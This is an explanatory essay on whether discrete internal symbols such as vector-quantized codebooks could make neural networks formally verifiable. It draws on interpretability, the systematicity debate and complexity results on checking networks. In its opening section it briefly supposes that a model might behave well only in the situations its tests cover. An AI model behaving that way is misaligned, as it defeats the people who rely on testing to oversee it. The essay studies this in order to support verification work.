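# Would forcing discrete internal symbols make a model's reasoning verifiable?

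## Symbols, discrete states and formal checking: what the question means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by correcting the network's errors over many examples. As the network runs, it passes long lists of numbers, called vectors, from one stage to the next. These vectors make up its internal state, which is continuous, meaning that each entry can take any value in a range, and small differences can matter. Some researchers have instead trained networks whose internal states must come from a finite list, as a letter comes from an alphabet. They hope that a computer could then check the network's reasoning the way it checks a program or a mathematical proof.

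A *discrete state* is a state that comes from a finite list. A *symbol* is a discrete state that stands for something and combines with other symbols by rules that depend only on their form. The digit 7 is a symbol because it stands for a number and anyone can work out 7 + 5 from the rules for digits, without picturing seven objects. A network's discrete states may not stand for anything or combine by such rules.

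Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, care about this because tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet. A model might behave well only in those. A proof about the model's internal reasoning would cover the rest, and proposals for AI with guaranteed safety depend on such proofs.

### How a transformer carries information

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "it" can pick up information from the vector at "dog" several words earlier. The MLP works on each position separately, passing its vector through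 thousands of simple units called neurons. Each part adds its result to the vector, and after the last layer the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

This running total is known as the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself but all layers communicate through it. The paper gives two reasons why the stream is hard to read. First, its coordinates are arbitrary. An engineer could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect the 212th entry of the vector to mean anything in particular. Second, many signals have to share the same few thousand dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has about 100 neurons before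 it for every dimension, and 100 more after it.

This kind of sharing is much older than transformers. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with the obvious scheme of using one unit per concept. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units encodes each item, and each unit helps encode many items. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from the units in the chimpanzee pattern change. The gorilla pattern uses many of the same units, so the network now also tends to infer that gorillas like onions. This generalization is useful and nobody had to program it, but because the fact about chimpanzees is spread over many shared connections, no one can point to a single place where it is stored.

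Continuity adds to the difficulty. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) point out in *Codebook Features* that no feature in a network is ever entirely off, whereas a flag in ordinary software is either on or off. Every feature in the network can therefore interact with every other.

None of this makes a distributed state unreadable in principle. "Distributed" is a broad term, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) applies to features involving anywhere from two neurons to a whole layer. Recent work also suggests that individual neurons are easier to interpret than the older literature found. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features extracted by a second, specially trained network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap,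 2026) found that facts do spread over many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) goes further and estimates, as a working hypothesis, that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. If these results hold up, the case for forced symbols has to rest on what a checker could do with them rather than on continuous networks being illegible.

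### Vector quantization, step by step

The usual way to force discreteness is vector quantization, which replaces a continuous vector with the closest entry, or *code*, in a learned list called the *codebook*. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the version that most later work follows, and *Generative Models* (2026) still explains the method in the same terms. In the 2017 network, an encoder turns an image or a sound into vectors, and a decoder rebuilds the original from them. Between the two is a *bottleneck*, where information must pass in a restricted form.

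Suppose the encoder produces the two-dimensional vector (0.9, 0.2), and the codebook holds four codes:

- code 1 = (0, 0)
- code 2 = (1, 0)
- code 3 = (1, 1)
- code 4 = (3, 2)

The squared distances from the vector to the four codes are 0.85, 0.05, 0.65 and 7.65. Code 2 is nearest, so the decoder receives (1, 0) in place of (0.9, 0.2). If the encoder had produced (0.8, 0.3), the decoder would also have received (1, 0), so the difference between the two vectors is lost. The code number 2 fully specifies what the decoder receives.

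Networks learn by gradients. For each number inside the network, the training procedure computes how a small change would raise or lower the final error, then adjusts the number to reduce the error. This is difficult with discrete codes because a small change to (0.9, 0.2) leaves code 2 the nearest, so the output does not change and the gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by treating the discrete choice as if it were not there. It computes the gradient at the decoder's input, (1, 0), and copies it unchanged to the encoder's output, (0.9, 0.2). If a larger second coordinate would reduce the error, the encoder learns to produce something like (0.9, 0.6), which is closer to code 3, so code 3 is chosen instead. The copied gradients are biased, as *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) acknowledges, but the method works well in practice.

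Because the copied gradient skips the codebook, the codes need a training signal of their own. With *z* for the encoder's output and *e* for the chosen code, the full quantity that training minimizes is

$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z] - e \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z - \mathrm{sg}[e] \rVert^2$$

where sg means "treat this as fixed". The middle term pulls the code towards the vectors that land on it, so code 2 would drift from (1, 0) towards (0.9, 0.2). The last term pulls the encoder's output towards its code and keeps it from wandering off.

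Restricting a model to discrete codes reduced its performance only slightly in tests by van den Oord and colleagues. On a standard set of small images, their model needed 4.67 bits per pixel value, compared with 4.51 for a continuous model and 5.14 for an earlier discrete method (lower is better). They also compressed larger images into a 32 by 32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512. This took about 43 times fewer bits than the originals, and the reconstructed images were only slightly blurrier.

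They also tried, without success, a more gradual scheme in which the network starts with a soft blend of codes that hardens into a single choice during training. When the network was trained from scratch, the decoder always learned to undo the blending, so the network kept using the continuous channel and no quantization took place.

### What formal verification requires

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system satisfies a given property on every allowed input. The proof requires an exact description of the system and a precise statement of the property, called the *specification*.

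Suppose a controller runs two traffic lights at a crossing. Each light is red, amber or green, which makes nine possible combinations, and a fixed rule determines which combination comes next. The specification is that the two lights are never green together. A verifier starts from the initial combination, follows the rule to every combination the controller can reach, and confirms that none of them has both lights green. This proves that the controller as described meets the specification, whereas an engineer who watches the crossing for a week and sees no fault has only tested it. The proof doesn't cover physical faults missing from the description, such as a lamp with crossed wires.

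The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. He knew this was an exaggeration. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he accepted trying every input as a proof when a function has finitely many inputs. Much of the appeal of discrete states comes from this exception, but finiteness alone helps a verifier very little. A 32 by 32 grid with 512 possible codes in each cell has 2<sup>9,216</sup> possible states, a number with more than 2,700 digits. An ordinary network is also finite, strictly speaking, because computers store "continuous" numbers in a fixed number of bits.

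A verifier also cannot check whether the specification captures what people meant by it. In November 2026 a mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day. Several independent programs had checked the proof, but the certificate also rests on the judgement of experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted the formal statement to make sure that it really was the Riemann hypothesis.

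### Four properties that people run together

"Discrete", "interpretable" and "verifiable" describe different qualities, though discussions of symbolic AI often treat them as one. There are at least four such qualities, and each can occur without some of the others.

| Property | What it means | A system that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | States come from a finite list | Randomly issued ticket numbers: discrete, but no digit contributes a meaning, so not compositional |
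| Compositional | Complex states consist of reusable parts, and the parts and their arrangement fix the meaning | Sentences in a script nobody has deciphered: compositional, but not readable |
| Readable by people | A person can tell what a state means | A recipe that ends "season to taste": readable, but not formally checkable |
| Formally checkable | A computer can prove a stated property for every allowed input | The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis: checkable, but too long for anyone to read |

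Checking also doesn't always require discreteness. The rule "halve the input" works on continuous numbers, and one line of algebra proves that the output is smaller than the input for any positive input. Vector quantization guarantees only the first property in the table. Each code is one of 512 index numbers, and nothing in the method gives codes 17 and 18 a shared part.

### Two answers and three tests

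Optimists hold that forcing a network to use discrete symbols gives it structure that a checker can use. A bottleneck leaves no room for faint background signals, so the network must use a limited set of distinctions, and training should favour those that matter for the task. Work on speech by van den Oord and colleagues provides some evidence for this. When they compressed recordings into codes and rebuilt them, the intonation changed but the words survived, even though the network was trained without word labels. Tamkin and colleagues, who put codebooks inside language models, hope to recover some of the clean separation of ordinary software, where each variable holds one kind of information.

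Sceptics answer that the symbols may only relabel the same distributed computation. A continuous network still computes each code from the one before, and the rule it follows is hard to read from its weights. Touretzky and Hinton built a rule-following system from a neural network in which many units represented each symbol and each unit helped represent many symbols. The system could be described correctly either as rules over symbols or as distributed activity. This supports the optimists, because it shows that a distributed network can carry out real symbolic reasoning. But Hinton and colleagues warned that higher-level descriptions may capture only the coarse features of the underlying mechanism, and a proof about a coarse description doesn't cover the details it leaves out.

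*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer built from units that each compute a named logical combination, such as "A and B". In its first layer, a handful of distinct operations performed nearly all the computation, each copied across roughly 180 units. By layers 9 and 10, each operation in use was a mixture of 15 to 40 units that had no name of its own, and no single unit reproduced it. The units take graded values, so the finding is more about named parts than discrete ones, but it fits what sceptics would predict.

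Three tests can separate the two answers in a given network.

A checker can list every state of the traffic lights, but not of the grid of codes. It can instead translate the network and the specification into one large formula over true/false variables and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. If the formula describes an allowed input that breaks the specification, and the solver shows that no assignment satisfies it, then the specification holds for every allowed input. However, the solver may not finish in a reasonable time.

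Discrete states are easier to check if they are built from reusable parts. If a network has a separate code for each fact of the form "X loves Y", a thousand names require about a million codes, and a checker has to treat each as a new case. If each state instead combines a part for X, a part for "loves" and a part for Y, one rule covers them all. Philosophers have long argued over a related pattern in human thought called systematicity, which means that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John".

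**Are the states labelled correctly?** Suppose engineers label one of a driving system's codes "pedestrian" because it was active in every picture of a pedestrian they checked. They then prove that the car brakes whenever the code is active. If the code actually responds to the painted stripes of a crossing, the proof is still valid, but the car does not brake for someone who steps into the road anywhere else.

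## The philosophical argument about systematic thought

Researchers argued over whether a network's states could have reusable parts long before anyone put a codebook inside a language model. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thoughts must have such parts, and that the neural networks of the time did not explain why they do. They defended the older "classical" view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a digital computer, against the connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units passing activity to one another. Their paper is about the minds of people and animals, but its distinctions also apply to any network with forced symbols.

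### Two conditions for a symbol system

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two conditions. First, its complex representations contain simpler ones, called constituents, and the meaning of the whole depends on the constituents and their arrangement. Second, its processes apply to representations because of this structure. For example, a rule that turns anything of the form "P and Q" into "P" derives "A" from "A and B", and "(A or B or C)" from "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)".

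Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". One writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". On the tape, the symbol for A is part of the symbol for "A and B". The network's "A and B" node has no part that means A. Its label does, but labels have no effect on how the network runs, so changing them would leave its activity the same. Changing the symbols on the tape would change what the first machine does.

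The same is true of the labels engineers give to codes. If they find that one code is active whenever there is a pedestrian ahead at night, and they label it "pedestrian and night", the word "and" is only in their label.

Spreading a node over many units does not give it constituents either. A distributed pattern has physical parts, but a constituent must itself be a representation, and the parts of a pattern over a thousand units may represent nothing on their own. Some connectionists proposed that the units stand for small features, so that the pattern for a cup includes a unit for "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this feature is part of a definition of cups, not part of the symbol in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

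A more promising proposal was to represent "John loves Mary" as a set of features: John-as-subject, loves, Mary-as-object. This works for one sentence but fails for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", because the set doesn't specify who is loved and who is hated, so it also fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features such as "agent of a loving of Mary" would fix this, but the network would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences. Some quantized networks have the same problem because they represent each state as a sum of several codes, and the sum shows which codes are present but not how they go together.

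### Why thought seems to need parts

The oldest argument for constituents starts from productivity, the apparent ability of people to understand indefinitely many sentences. A finite set of rules for building longer expressions from shorter ones explains this ability. But nobody actually understands an unlimited number of sentences, and the connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that people are much good at nesting clauses, citing "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the objection weak, since people easily understand phrases like "a dog that chased a cat that ate a rat". Still, they put productivity aside and argued from a premise their opponents would find harder to reject.

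That premise is systematicity. Speakers of English who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Unlike a tourist who has memorized a phrase book, a native speaker never knows only one of the two. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that animals' abilities are systematic too. An animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can presumably learn to pick the reverse. They call a mind with arbitrary gaps "punctate" and hold that such minds do not occur. The classical explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, so anyone who can think one can think the other. *Systematicity redux* notes that some critics deny that thought is systematic.

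The parts also have to keep their meaning from one thought to the next. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference holds only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. The connectionist Paul Smolensky had suggested that a network would represent coffee differently depending on its context, such as in a can or on a tree. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that similar meanings are not enough to make an inference valid. A verifier has the same problem with a code whose meaning shifts slightly between contexts, because it could chain two steps that share the code and still reach a false conclusion.

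Their last pattern, inferential coherence, comes closest to what a verifier needs. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". A network could easily fail on the third premise, because it may have an unrelated node for each one. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that nothing in the architecture rules out arbitrary restrictions, such as drawing the inference only from premises learned on Tuesdays.

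Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a designer could build a network with no gaps in what it can represent, for example by adding a node for "b loves a" whenever there is one for "a loves b". But this only stipulates the pattern, and an explanation would have to identify a mechanism that enforces it. The only such mechanism they knew of was a classical symbol system. They had no objection to a network implementing one, much as a computer implements a programming language in electronic switches. The symbols would then explain systematic thought, and the network would explain only how the brain runs them.

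### Four codes that behave perfectly

The argument is about explanation, so showing that a network behaves systematically does not answer it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, where *a* and *b* are individuals and *R* is a relation such as "loves". The simplest way to store the language is as a list of four items. A mind with this list makes no mistakes, but the list doesn't explain why it contains all four sentences rather than three, because bRa could be deleted without affecting the others.

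The list could also be a codebook, with code 1 for aRa, code 2 for aRb, code 3 for bRa and code 4 for bRb. A network restricted to these codes would be fully discrete and could behave perfectly. But no code has a part that stands for *a*, so discreteness does not guarantee compositional structure.

A verifier could still check four codes one at a time, but could hardly check the million that a thousand names would need. Goodale and Mascarenhas remark that a list is probably the most efficient way to implement such a small language. If so, a training procedure that rewards efficiency would not favor splitting the codes into parts when there are few combinations to store.

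Goodale and Mascarenhas were responding to Lake and Baroni, who claimed in 2023 that a specially trained transformer had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They object, among other things, that the claim rests entirely on the model's behaviour. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) also find that much of the machine-learning literature confuses behavioural systematicity, which shows in a model's answers, with representational systematicity, which is a property of its internal states. Most benchmarks measure the behavioural kind, although Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about internal states.

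Psychologists have long known that performance on a test can differ from the ability it is meant to measure. Vegner and colleagues describe a task in which an animal sees a pair of items and has to choose another pair that shows the same relation, such as two matching shapes. Researchers took success as a sign that the animal understood "same" and "different", but later experiments showed that some animals solved the task by responding to how varied the items were. A child can also fail a test of something they know because they are distracted. Likewise, a network may have well-structured states in one component but not benefit from them because a later component handles them badly.

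How much a behavioural test reveals also depends on what the model saw in training. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that the computer scientist Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic model can handle the new sentence "Mary loves John" if it has already seen Mary as a subject and John as an object. A strongly systematic model can handle words in positions where it has never seen them, including inside embedded clauses. Only strong systematicity is much evidence that the model has a single representation of Mary usable anywhere, and even then Vegner and colleagues want researchers to confirm it by examining the model's internal states.

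Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why no minds have gaps, but a verifier only needs to know whether one particular network does. For the four-sentence language, the verifier could find out by testing the network on every sentence. For any realistic language, the verifier needs some fact about the network that covers the untested sentences, and the obvious candidate is a constituent that many sentences share.

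### Smolensky's reply, in numbers

Smolensky (1990) accepted that networks need a way to represent structure and proposed one in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He treats a sentence as a set of roles, such as agent (the one who loves) and patient (the one who is loved), each with a filler, such as John or Mary. The network represents every role and every filler as a vector. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The resulting grid of numbers is the tensor product, written with ⊗. The sum of these bindings represents the whole sentence.

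Take agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1), and on a separate set of units John = (1, 0) and Mary = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same throughout, "John loves Mary" becomes

$$\text{John}\otimes\text{agent} + \text{Mary}\otimes\text{patient} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "Mary loves John" becomes

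$$\text{Mary}\otimes\text{agent} + \text{John}\otimes\text{patient} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The network identifies who does the loving by multiplying the matrix by the agent vector. The result is (1, 0), which is John, for the first sentence and (0, 1), which is Mary, for the second. Multiplying by the patient vector recovers the other person. Both sentences contain the same two fillers and the same two roles, and the same multiplication identifies the agent in each.

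In this version a person can read each unit, since the top-left entry simply means "John is the agent". The method does not depend on that. Rotate the role vectors to agent = (0.6, 0.8) and patient = (−0.8, 0.6), and the filler vectors to John = (0.96, 0.28) and Mary = (−0.28, 0.96). The two sentences are now

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\-0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}-0.936&0.352\\0.352&0.936\end{pmatrix}$$

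All four units are active in both sentences, and none stands for anything a person could name. Yet multiplying the first matrix by the agent vector gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and −0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28, which is exactly the vector for John. Multiplying the second matrix by the agent vector gives the vector for Mary. This works because the agent vector multiplied by itself is 1 and the agent vector multiplied by the patient vector is 0, so the patient's filler drops out.

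Any vector could fill the agent role in this calculation, and the multiplication would return it unchanged, so the fillers need not come from a finite list. Compositional structure therefore does not require discrete states. Together with the four-code example, this shows that neither property requires the other.

This method can't always recover each part exactly. Suppose the patient vector were (0.6, 0.8) while the agent vector stayed at (1, 0). Multiplying "John loves Mary" by the agent vector would then give John plus 0.6 of Mary. The network could still recover John exactly by multiplying by (1, −0.75), but only because neither role vector is a multiple of the other. With more roles, the role vectors must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and this requires at least as many units as roles. Transformers squeeze many signals into a smaller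 number of dimensions, so a verifier can't assume that every part can be recovered exactly.

Holding several sentences in one state causes a different problem. Adding the original matrices for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" gives a matrix with 1 in every position. Adding "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary" gives the same matrix, so the state does not show which pair is stored. Smolensky shows that no choice of vectors avoids this collision as long as a sentence is only a sum of its bindings. The network can avoid it by using tensor products recursively to bind each sentence to its own role, such as "first clause". In the example, this doubles the number of units from four to eight. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, one level of structure takes 1,000 units, and binding the result to another 10-unit role takes 10,000.

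Smolensky also did not want to build a network that merely runs symbolic rules, because he expected it to be as brittle as ordinary symbolic AI. He wanted the network to process these representations by satisfying many soft constraints at once, and he held that symbolic rules could only approximate what it did. That may be an advantage in a model of the mind, but it limits verification, because a proof about the symbolic rules would cover the network only as far as the approximation holds. Hinton and colleagues had warned of the same limitation in higher-level descriptions.

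### Whether the recovered parts do anything

Fodor and McLaughlin rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990). Aydede explains their reasoning in *Language of Thought*. Fodor and McLaughlin stipulate that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other occurs. The word "John" meets this condition in a written sentence. In the rotated example, the vector (0.96, 0.28) does not appear among the four units until something multiplies the matrix by the agent vector. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that an absent part cannot cause anything, so the network's processes cannot be sensitive to it. They say that such a state at most represents a structure without having one.

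The philosopher Tim van Gelder had argued in 1990 that this standard is too narrow. Written sentences are concatenative, meaning that their parts sit side by side. A representation can instead be functionally compositional, meaning that a reliable procedure can build it from its parts and recover them, even if the parts are not visible in it. For example, let John be 1 and Mary be 2, and encode a sentence as 2 to the power of the agent times 3 to the power of the patient. "John loves Mary" is then 2 × 9 = 18, and "Mary loves John" is 4 × 3 = 12. The number 18 does not contain a symbol for John, but factoring it shows that he is the agent. Two codes in a codebook could be related in the same way, so a verifier should not conclude from a flat list of code numbers that the codes have no structure.

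Aydede argues that both camps attach too much importance to how a system stores its parts. If a network satisfies Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions, it has a language of thought, whether or not the parts are explicitly present. He considers it an open empirical question whether a network can respond to structure that is only implicit, and reports that David Chalmers claimed to have built one that does. Fodor and McLaughlin's argument relies on a general principle of nomological necessity, or necessity under the laws of nature. Hadley points out that if their analysis is correct, it is doubtful that any connectionist system of the time would do better than Smolensky's. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky's model as an explanation of systematicity that does not implement a classical system. Fodor remained unconvinced, and in *Connectionism and the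 problem of systematicity (continued)* (1997) he compared Smolensky's later account, in which the encoded structures explain compositionality without causing anything, to the offer of a free lunch.

Verification depends on whether the parts of such a network's representation affect later processing, and much less on whether the network counts as classical. The representation alone can't show this, because the same matrix could feed a layer that multiplies it by the agent vector or a layer that treats it as a single pattern and looks up a stored response. The part for John has a separate effect on what happens next only in the first case. An experimenter could tell the cases apart by subtracting John ⊗ agent from the state and adding Mary ⊗ agent. If the network then behaves as it would after reading "Mary loves Mary", and the same test works for many other pairs of names, that is good evidence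 that the later layers use the agent part.

### Symbol systems with gaps

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa rejected an assumption the argument has made so far, that constituents would at least guarantee systematicity. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his counterexample, a machine that builds sentences from the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program allows it to write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Its representations are compositional, since they consist of reusable parts with fixed meanings, yet it has the kind of gap that classical systems were supposed to exclude. Adding recursion does not close the gap, because a machine that can put "not" in front of any sentence can also write "not not" but does not thereby gain the ability to swap John and Mary.

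Aizawa draws an analogy with astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model allowed them to, so he had to add an assumption that tied their motion to the Sun's. Copernicus's Sun-centred model explains the fact without an added assumption. According to Aizawa, connectionism and classicism are both like Ptolemy's model, because each needs an added assumption to explain systematicity. Eponon and colleagues extend the point to modern techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. They see these techniques as corrections to an architecture that still does not require systematicity, and a codebook could be seen the same way.

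Defenders of the classical view reply that symbol systems are systematic by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas give an example with three terms, *a*, *b* and *c*. The simplest grammar lets any term go in any position. A grammar with a gap has to divide the terms into two groups and add a rule that only *a* may come first and only *b* and *c* may follow. That grammar is strictly more complicated, so nobody would adopt it without a reason. Phillips and Wilson were dissatisfied with this defence. In 2014 they used category theory, a branch of mathematics about structure-preserving relations, to define the class of symbolic theories that have to be systematic.

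The appeal to simplicity is reasonable when theorists are choosing between explanations of the mind, but it gives a verifier much less assurance, because training produces whatever fits the data. If sentences like "Mary loves John" rarely occur in the data, a network that can't handle them may fit as well as one that can. An explicit symbol system can also have gaps. But Aizawa's machine still has an advantage over a network with unrelated codes, because its restriction is written in its program, where a checker can find it without trying every sentence.

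### What a codebook leaves undone

Suppose designers address this by giving each state two slots, one for the agent's code and one for the patient's, both drawn from the same list of 1,000 names. Every state is now discrete and has explicit parts, so Fodor and McLaughlin's objection does not apply. Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition may still fail, because the next layer can compute any function of the two codes. It could answer "who does the loving?" correctly for nearly all of the million possible pairs and give an unrelated answer for forty of them. The codebook does not prevent this, because it restricts which states can occur but not what the network computes from them.

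*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats compositional representations and structure-sensitive operations as separate requirements that call for different evidence. Extensive tests on unfamiliar inputs can probe the operations, but studying the representations requires an architecture that researchers can inspect. A random sample of 1,000 pairs has only about a 4% chance of including any of the forty bad ones, though, so tests would probably miss them.

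The designers could instead wire the network so that the layer answering the question receives only the agent's slot. The answer then cannot depend on the patient, so a checker has to go through 1,000 cases instead of a million. If the layer copies the code, a single rule covers every name. But this guarantee comes from a restriction on the operation that the designers added to the codebook. If the layer receives both slots, the checker has to prove from the network's weights, which are still continuous numbers, that the patient doesn't affect the answer.

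## What complexity theory says about checking discrete networks

Proving that the patient never affects the answer is an instance of the *reachability problem*. Given a network and descriptions of its allowed inputs and forbidden outputs, the problem is to determine whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. If none does, the network meets its specification. In the example, the allowed inputs are the million pairs of names, and an output is forbidden if it names anyone but the agent. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size. It shows how hard reachability can get and whether discrete states make it easier.

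### Why checking a network is hard

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that doubling the size of the problem multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Nobody has found a fast algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For reachability, the certificate is an input that breaks the specification. A bug is therefore easy to confirm once someone finds it, but there may be no short proof that a network has no bugs.

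Much of the theory concerns networks of ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that reachability, the question of whether any allowed input leads to a bad output, is NP-complete for these networks when linear inequalities describe the inputs and outputs. Earlier researchers had argued that one could guess a bad input and run the network on it, but they had not shown that a bad input with a short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which units are on. Each unit then either passes on its total or outputs zero, so the network becomes a set of linear equations. Together with inequalities that keep the "on" totals from being negative and the "off" totals from being positive, these equations form a linear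 program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The guess is the hard part, because 50 units allow about 10<sup>15</sup> on-off patterns. If the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Sälzer and Lange build logical formulas out of ReLU units. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or B or C" becomes

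$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$$

If all three are false, this equals 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the result is 1. "Not A" is 1 − *a*. A network that adds up the outputs of 200 such clauses can reach 200 only if some assignment makes all the clauses true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the problem that SAT solvers work on, and it is NP-complete.

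This construction works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a continuous network also accepts values such as 0.4. Sälzer and Lange therefore add a part that computes ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) − ½, which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1, and require its output to be zero. So they prove that checking continuous networks is hard by making them behave like discrete ones. A network with discrete inputs doesn't need the extra part. The problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when the network has only one hidden layer, or when its weights take just three values, such as −1, 0 and 1.

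### What quantization changes

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, seemed to show that quantization makes networks harder to verify. Quantization here means computing with numbers of few bits, not using a codebook. They proved that checking quantized networks against bit-vector specifications, which can refer to the individual bits of a number, is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. That class of problems, PSPACE, contains NP, and researchers believe it is larger. Since deciding whether a bit-vector formula can be true is only NP-complete, they concluded that the additional hardness came from the quantized networks.

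The proof relies on numbers with a huge number of bits. In the statement "for every *x* there is a *y* that differs from it", *x* and *y* can each be true (1) or false (0). The two-bit number 01 lists the possible values of *x*, and 10 lists a value of *y* for each. Comparing the two numbers bit by bit shows that *y* differs from *x* in both cases. A statement with 30 "for every" variables needs numbers of 2<sup>30</sup> bits, more than a billion, but the description of the problem stays short because it only has to state the number of bits. Engineers typically quantize networks to about 8 bits.

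*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) corrected the common reading of this result. If the network's weights are already stored in the arithmetic it runs on, reachability is NP-complete for both kinds of specification. A checker can guess an input, run the network and look at the output, and the input is never much longer than the network's description. The PSPACE result applies to networks whose weights are given as exact fractions, with the arithmetic specified separately. In the table, fixed-point numbers have a set number of binary digits after the point, and floating-point numbers have an exponent that moves the point. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificate and the time to check it can be exponentially large.

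| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights and exact arithmetic | NP-complete | Not considered |
| Weights already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, fixed-point arithmetic given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, floating-point arithmetic given separately, exponent width constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
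| Exact weights, any floating-point arithmetic given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, and in NEXPTIME |

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump from NP to PSPACE to the richer specification language, not to quantization. Their own results suggest that the jump requires both a bit-vector specification and a separately stated arithmetic, because bit-vector specifications leave the problem NP-complete when the weights are already quantized. With a linear specification, wide numbers don't cause the jump, because if any bad input exists, one with a short description does too.

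A trained network with a codebook is closest to the second row of the table. Finding the nearest code is quick, so a guessed input can still be checked quickly by running the network, and the layers between the codes can still contain clauses like the one above. By this measure, the problem is as hard with discrete codes as without them.

### Questions that finiteness makes answerable

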